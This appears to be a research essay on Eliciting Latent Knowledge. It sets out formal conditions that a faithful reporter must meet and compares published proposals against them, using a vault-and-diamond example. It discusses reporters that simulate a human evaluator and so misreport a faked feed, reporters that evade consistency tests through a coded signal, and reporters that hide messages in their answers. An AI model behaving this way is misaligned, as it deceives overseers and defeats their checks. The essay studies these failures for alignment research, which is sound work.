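The model can also use information that doesn't show up in the lens at all. The researchers gave it passages with lines of a fixed width and either asked it to continue the text or asked about the width. They then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

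| Task | Number words in the lens | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, breaking the line at the right place | None | The line breaks at the same place |
| State the width | At 20 positions | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | At more than 20 positions | The answer changes from F to S |

The same pattern appeared across 11 passages. The model must track the width to break lines correctly, so it represents the width in a form that the lens doesn't turn into numbers. When someone asks about the width, the number appears. Of these experiments, this one is closest to ELK's picture of a predictor that uses a quantity without having it ready in human terms, and it is encouraging that the model can make the translation itself.

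This is still an easy translation, because the width of a line is a human concept and anyone can check the answer by counting, so the truth and a careful person's belief are the same. The study's other examples come a little closer to the overseer's problem. The lens showed a model identifying what a protein does from its raw sequence, which most readers couldn't do, and flagging suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In both cases, people have words for what the model found. The basic lens scores only single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so if a predictor tracked something that people have no word for, the lens could at best show the nearest words.

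## What formal conditions would a solution have to meet?

Experiments can suggest that a particular network uses human concepts, but a solution that works for every network needs a precise statement of the conditions that c, the intended mapping from the predictor's states to the human's, must satisfy. Eight conditions cover most of the failures researchers have found so far.

A wrong reporter can meet any one of the eight conditions. Five of them come from published work: agreement with confident human answers, dependence on more than the observations, commutation with interventions, a restricted class of mappings, and ARC's limit on overhead. The other three, reconstructed from counterexamples and border cases, concern questions without a clear referent, recoding of the predictor, and stability as people and models learn.

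### Agreement, and more than the footage

Let E be the set of situations in which people are confident of the answer and right. A mapping meets the agreement condition if, for every state s′ in E and every question q that people can answer there,

Answer(q, c(s′)) = the answer people give.

This excludes a dictionary that gets ordinary cases wrong, such as one that calls the vault empty when everyone can see the diamond. In the example with two latents, d for the diamond and k for a fake feed, k is always 0 in E, so "d", "d or k", "d and not k" and "exactly one of d and k" all agree with the training answers.

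The observation condition excludes the indirect mapping c*. A mapping factors through the observations if some function g satisfies

c(s′) = g(O′(s′)) for every s′.

The intended mapping should instead assign different human states to at least two states that produce the same footage. In the example, the screen shows a diamond in three of the four situations. The rule "d or k" answers yes in all three, so the condition removes it. Every other rule answers yes in some of the three and no in others, so it passes. That includes "exactly one of d and k", which is wrong in both situations that training left out.

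The condition removes very little in larger examples too. With three kinds of fakery, 16,384 rules fit the training answers. Only one of them depends on the screen alone, because training already fixes the answer for each of the two things the screen can show. The condition therefore leaves 16,383 rules. A reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed meets it, and so does a human simulator that makes one arbitrary exception. The condition also makes sense only for facts that footage can misrepresent, since the right answer to "Does the screen show a diamond?" does depend on the screen alone.

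Some entrants in the contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to enforce something similar by withholding the video from the reporter. A separate model would compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates a person watching the video and stores only that person's conclusions. The reporter never receives the video, but its answers still depend only on the video. Giving the reporter a random selection of the predictor's activations has a related weakness. If human simulation needs far fewer activations than direct translation, almost any selection that allows translation also allows simulation.

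### Commutation, and the meaning of "cut the feed"

Christiano's commutation condition compares a change in the predictor's model with the same change in the human's:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Let t be "cut the fake feed". In the human's model, cutting the feed doesn't move the diamond, so the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" should be the same before and after. Suppose an engineer has already specified f′ for this change as "set k to 0 and leave d alone".

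The situation (d = 0, k = 1) then becomes (0, 0), where the training answer is no, and (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), where it is yes. A rule that commutes with the change must therefore answer no at (0, 1) and yes at (1, 1), and only "d" does both. Two ordinary labels and one intervention thus determine the answers in the two situations that nobody could label.

But to specify f′, the engineer would have to know which of the predictor's quantities to leave unchanged. If f′ is learned in training along with c, "d or k" passes again. The learned version of "cut the feed" can send (0, 1) to (1, 0), which means putting a diamond in the vault when the fake is switched off. The reporter answers yes before and after, and k is 0 afterwards, so nothing looks wrong.

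The other rules can pass in the same way. For any rule r that fits the training answers, let f′ send (d, k) to (r(d, k), 0). In the new situation k is 0, so the rule's answer is the value of the first latent, which is r(d, k). This is the same as the original answer, so the equation holds. If f′ is learned, the condition therefore excludes none of these rules in this example.

Abram Demski's entry in the ARC contest used the reporter to define interventions. To work out what would follow if a question had a different answer, training finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, and recomputes everything downstream. A person then judges whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible.

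The Alignment Research Center replied by describing a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state, called the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of an imagined change and gives the answers a person would expect if that change had happened. Altering the signal can take a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model, so the search will choose it, and the answers will pass every consistency test.

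The condition moves the reference problem from objects to interventions. The owner now has to say which change to the predictor stands for cutting the feed, rather than which part of the predictor stands for the diamond. Defining that change by its effect on the diamond would again raise the question of which part stands for the diamond.

The regress can stop at actions that the predictor already takes as inputs, such as a command to a particular switch. The owner and the predictor share these commands, as the old and new models do in de Blanc's method. But this helps only if the owner knows what the command does. An owner facing an undetectable fake may not know which switch to turn off.

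### A restricted class of mappings

Even with suitable interventions, researchers have to choose a class of mappings, V, before they examine the network, and accept c only if it belongs to V. This restriction condition excludes mappings that contain the whole answer themselves. Without some such limit, almost any network implements any algorithm for its task, as the theorem from Sutter and colleagues shows.

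Nobody has a principled way to choose V. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem with an older debate about whether a powerful probe finds the answers in the network or memorises them. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but they never agreed on a standard.

Researchers usually restrict the mapping to linear ones, but parasite features can still pass. In the vault, one direction might separate day from night and another might control whether the forecast shows a diamond. A linear mapping could combine the two, and an experiment would then suggest that the predictor uses nightfall to predict whether the diamond is there.

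Sutter and colleagues argue in *Parasite Features* that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. Excluding parasites would also require the two directions to be causally connected in ordinary operation, a condition they acknowledge is hard to define for a deep network.

### Questions without one clear referent

The intended mapping may have no value for "soul" or "phlogiston", and "jade" may have two. A solution needs a defined response in these cases. One way to define it is to let C be the set of mappings that are acceptable for a given question. The reporter then follows four rules:

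- If every mapping in C gives yes, answer yes.
- If every mapping in C gives no, answer no.
- If they disagree, say that the answer depends on what the question means.
- If C is empty, say that the question's terms don't fit the situation.

This condition extends Hartry Field's rule for terms such as Newton's "mass". It excludes a reporter that makes up a definite answer when none exists. Christiano and colleagues require less because they set borderline cases aside, but in the strawberry example they accept an answer amounting to "something happened that you don't understand".

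If C contains all four rules in the two-latent example, the reporter answers correctly whenever k is 0 and declines to answer whenever k is 1. It never gives a wrong answer, but it also never confirms that the diamond is safe while a fake is running. This result depends on which rules C contains. If C contains only "d or k", the reporter reports a diamond in an empty vault even though it follows the procedure correctly.

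### Recoding the predictor

A predictor can store the same information in different forms. Let e be a reversible recoding of its states that leaves all its forecasts unchanged. If a training method returns c for the original predictor and c″ for the recoded one, the recoding condition requires

c″(e(s′)) = c(s′).

The owner should get the same answer about the same situation, whichever form the predictor uses to represent it. This requirement applies to the method that selects the reporter, since any single mapping can be rewritten for a different form.

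Another contest entry, by Sam Marks, shows why it is needed. The entry required reporters to be continuous. Imagine a series of robberies in which the thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera. Raising the screen takes 1 second in the first attempt, 0.5 seconds in the second, 0.25 in the third, and so on. By the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames, so the video doesn't show it going up. The direct translator reports every time that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports the same for the first nine attempts and then abruptly changes its answer, although the ninth and tenth attempts hardly differ. A penalty for abrupt changes might expose the human simulator.

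The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two situations are. The obvious candidate is the distance between the predictor's activations, but the Alignment Research Center points out that this can mislead if the predictor stores its beliefs as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" would then barely change the list but greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator would look discontinuous and a human simulator might look smoother. Asking for forecasts that vary continuously doesn't solve this either, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

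The two-latent example shows how much can depend on the form. Suppose again that the predictor stores u instead of d, where u is 1 when exactly one of d and k is 1. An engineer who sees only two stored numbers might then define "cut the feed" as "set k to 0 and leave u alone". The results reverse:

| Requirement | "d" | "d or k" | "d and not k" | "Exactly one of d and k" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the training answers | passes | passes | passes | passes |
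| Depend on more than the screen | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Commute with "set k to 0 and leave d alone" | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Commute with "set k to 0 and leave u alone" | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Commute with some learned version of "cut the feed" | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Use one latent, if the predictor stores d and k | passes | fails | fails | fails |
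| Use one latent, if the predictor stores u and k | fails | fails | fails | passes |

Preferring single latents selects the truth in one form of the model, but in the other form it selects a rule that is wrong about every fake. The same is true of preferring small interventions. A method that always returned the human simulator would easily meet the recoding condition, because the simulator uses only the forecast, which recoding doesn't change.

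### Stability as people and models learn

The owner's concepts will also change. Suppose the owner learns to distinguish natural diamonds from synthetic ones. Let Ŝ be the states of the refined human model, π the function from Ŝ to S that forgets the new distinction, and ĉ the mapping from the predictor's states to Ŝ. Stability requires

π(ĉ(s′)) = c(s′).

Translating into the refined model and then dropping the distinction it adds should give the old translation. The refined model can describe the stone in more detail, but "there is a diamond" should stay true. Similarly, when the predictor learns a new way to represent a situation, the human state assigned to that situation should change only if the new representation also differs on the facts.

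This condition excludes a reporter that starts as a direct translator and adds a human simulator when the predictor develops a new forecasting method. But a reporter can be consistently wrong. If nothing the owner learns would expose the fake, a human simulator will keep reporting that the diamond is there.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using improvements in human judgement to train the reporter. Developers would train a language model on oversight of varying quality, tell it the quality each time, and ask it for an "ideal" evaluator's judgement once it is in use. The hope is that the model has latent knowledge of what such an evaluator would conclude.

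The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered a version of this in 2022, in which each judgement is labelled with a number n for how careful the evaluator was. The labels help because a reporter that imitated one very careful evaluator throughout would fail to copy the careless evaluators' mistakes and so do badly in training. But the reporter might just learn how judgements vary with n in the data. If n runs from 1 to 10 in training and someone enters 1,000, a typing error could be the most likely explanation under the reporter's model. A model that understands the words "ideal evaluator" may handle the request better, but ARC's argument shows that nothing in the training data guarantees it.

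### Similar cost and similar forecasts

ARC's own problem statement adds a limit on cost. Christiano and colleagues start with a benchmark, which consists of a network architecture, a loss and a training algorithm with no provision for honest answers. A solution adds the ability to answer questions, subject to three limits:

- Training uses a similar amount of computation.
- The finished model runs in similar time.
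- When nobody asks it a question, it achieves a similar loss.

"Similar" has no numerical definition here. The limits exclude methods that a developer would abandon for a cheaper one, such as having people investigate everything the predictor has learned. The requirement on loss also counts against training only in simulation, where a programmer knows every answer, if the model then forecasts the real world less well. The rule "d or k" meets all three limits because the predictor already computes it to forecast the screen.

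### Published definitions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the whole problem. It represents the environment as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. It calls an agent robustly capable if the agent chooses the best available policy however the probabilities in the environment shift.

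Their definition of honesty uses a second diagram, which represents the agent's beliefs. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if no other value of Y is more probable in that diagram, given what the agent observes. A solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces an agent that is both honest and robustly capable.

Honesty in this sense doesn't guarantee truth. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate will sometimes make an honest mistake. But if an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, and the agent is capable enough, the paper proves that its honest answers are the true ones. One might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding truth, but evaluators can reward only what they believe to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

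- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator.

The vault's owner is in the second position when the feed is genuine in every training case. The result follows almost directly from its assumption, since the honest agent and the simulator perform equally well in training. The theorem doesn't rule out penalties on the reporter's internal computation, which could break the tie.

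Several of the eight conditions have counterparts in this definition. Perfect feedback in training corresponds to agreement, and robust capability partly serves the purpose of ARC's requirement on loss. The definition sets no limit on running time. The larger difference is that Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, each with its own name, and that every question names one of them. In effect, they take c as given, so they don't need commutation, restriction or recoding.

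If the predictor stores only u and k, no variable is named "diamond", so their definition doesn't yet apply. They acknowledge this and ask what an honest answer would be when a variable corresponds to nothing in the agent's world model. They leave ontology mismatch and reference to future work.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals more directly with translation. It describes a person's beliefs with a set of features, a function that gives the strength of each feature in a course of events, and another that gives the strengths the person would infer from observations. It then defines linear translations from one set of features to another and connects them to the question of when one belief model covers another. Linearity is the kind of restriction on mappings that the triviality theorem makes necessary. It carries the same risk of excluding the correct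 translation, which may not be linear.

### The proposals compared

The table below checks the main proposals against the eight conditions. "Met" means the method would enforce the condition, "not met" means it would accept some reporter that violates the condition, and "unknown" means nobody has shown either. The verdicts assume ARC's worst case, and several are judgements that have not been proved.

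| Proposal | Agreement | More than the footage | Commutation | Restricted class | Unclear questions | Recoding | Stability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident labels alone | met | not met | not met | not met | not met | not met | not met | met |
| Penalty on the reporter's length | met | not met | not met | met | not met | not met | not met | met |
| Continuous reporters | met | not met | not met | met | not met | not met | unknown | unknown |
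| Compressed predictor state | met | not met | not met | not met | not met | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Answers useful to a second AI | met | met | not met | not met | not met | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Interventions defined by the reporter | met | not met | met only for learned interventions | not met | not met | not met | unknown | unknown |
| A series of stronger predictors | met | not met | not met | met | not met | unknown | not met | unknown |
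| Evaluation-conditioned training | met | not met | not met | not met | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Causal abstraction with linear maps | met | not met | met for the swaps tested | met | not met | not met | unknown | unknown |
| Natural latents | met | not met | not met | not met | unknown | met | unknown | unknown |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | met | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

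No proposal is known to handle unclear questions, largely because researchers have designed and tested methods on questions with clear answers. Natural latents meet the recoding condition because measures of uncertainty don't depend on how a predictor labels its states. The translation theorem also meets this condition, by proving only that a suitable function exists, without limiting how complicated it can be. Most entries in the anomaly detection row are unknown because the method still lacks an adequate definition of an explanation.

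A second AI that rewards informative answers pushes the reporter to convey information that isn't in the footage. But the reporter can earn the reward by hiding messages in its answers, so meeting this condition doesn't make the answers more truthful.

### Could any method meet all eight?

In the two-latent example, the strictest form of the recoding condition rules out the right answer. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, whether or not anyone fakes the feed. The situations (0, 1) and (1, 1) are then equally probable, and the screen shows a diamond in both. Storing u instead of d swaps their labels but leaves the forecasts, the probabilities and the training answers unchanged.

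A method that uses only this information and ignores the predictor's coding can't tell the two situations apart, so it must give them the same answer. The true answers are no and yes, so the method can't select "d". If it answers yes to both, it has selected "d or k", which the observation condition excludes. If it answers no to both, it has selected "d and not k". That rule never approves an empty vault, so in this small world the owner can have a safe reporter but not an accurate one.

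A predictor can remove the symmetry if it also forecasts what the screen will show after someone cuts power to the faking device. It would forecast an empty pedestal for (0, 1) and a diamond for (1, 1). Exchanging the two situations would then change a forecast, so a method could distinguish them without relying on the coding. The owner would still have to know that the command to cut the power does so and doesn't start a different fake.

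No fixed class of mappings stays the same under every reversible recoding of the activations unless it is so large that it hardly restricts anything. For example, a linear mapping stays linear under a rotation of the activation space, but a nonlinear recoding can make it nonlinear. A reasonable compromise is to require the same answers only under recodings that preserve the class, such as linear recodings for linear mappings. The method then depends on an assumption about how real networks store information, which may not hold.

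The stability condition needs an exception for concepts that people abandon. If the refined human model no longer contains phlogiston, no function π can recover the old answers about it, so the reporter should explain the change instead of preserving the translation.

The limit on compute could be the hardest condition to reconcile with the others. In the worst cases that Christiano and colleagues describe, the function for "diamond" is longer than the predictor, and a correct reporter may exist but need more compute than ARC allows. Nobody has proved that training produces such a predictor, or that every predictor has a translation within ARC's limit.
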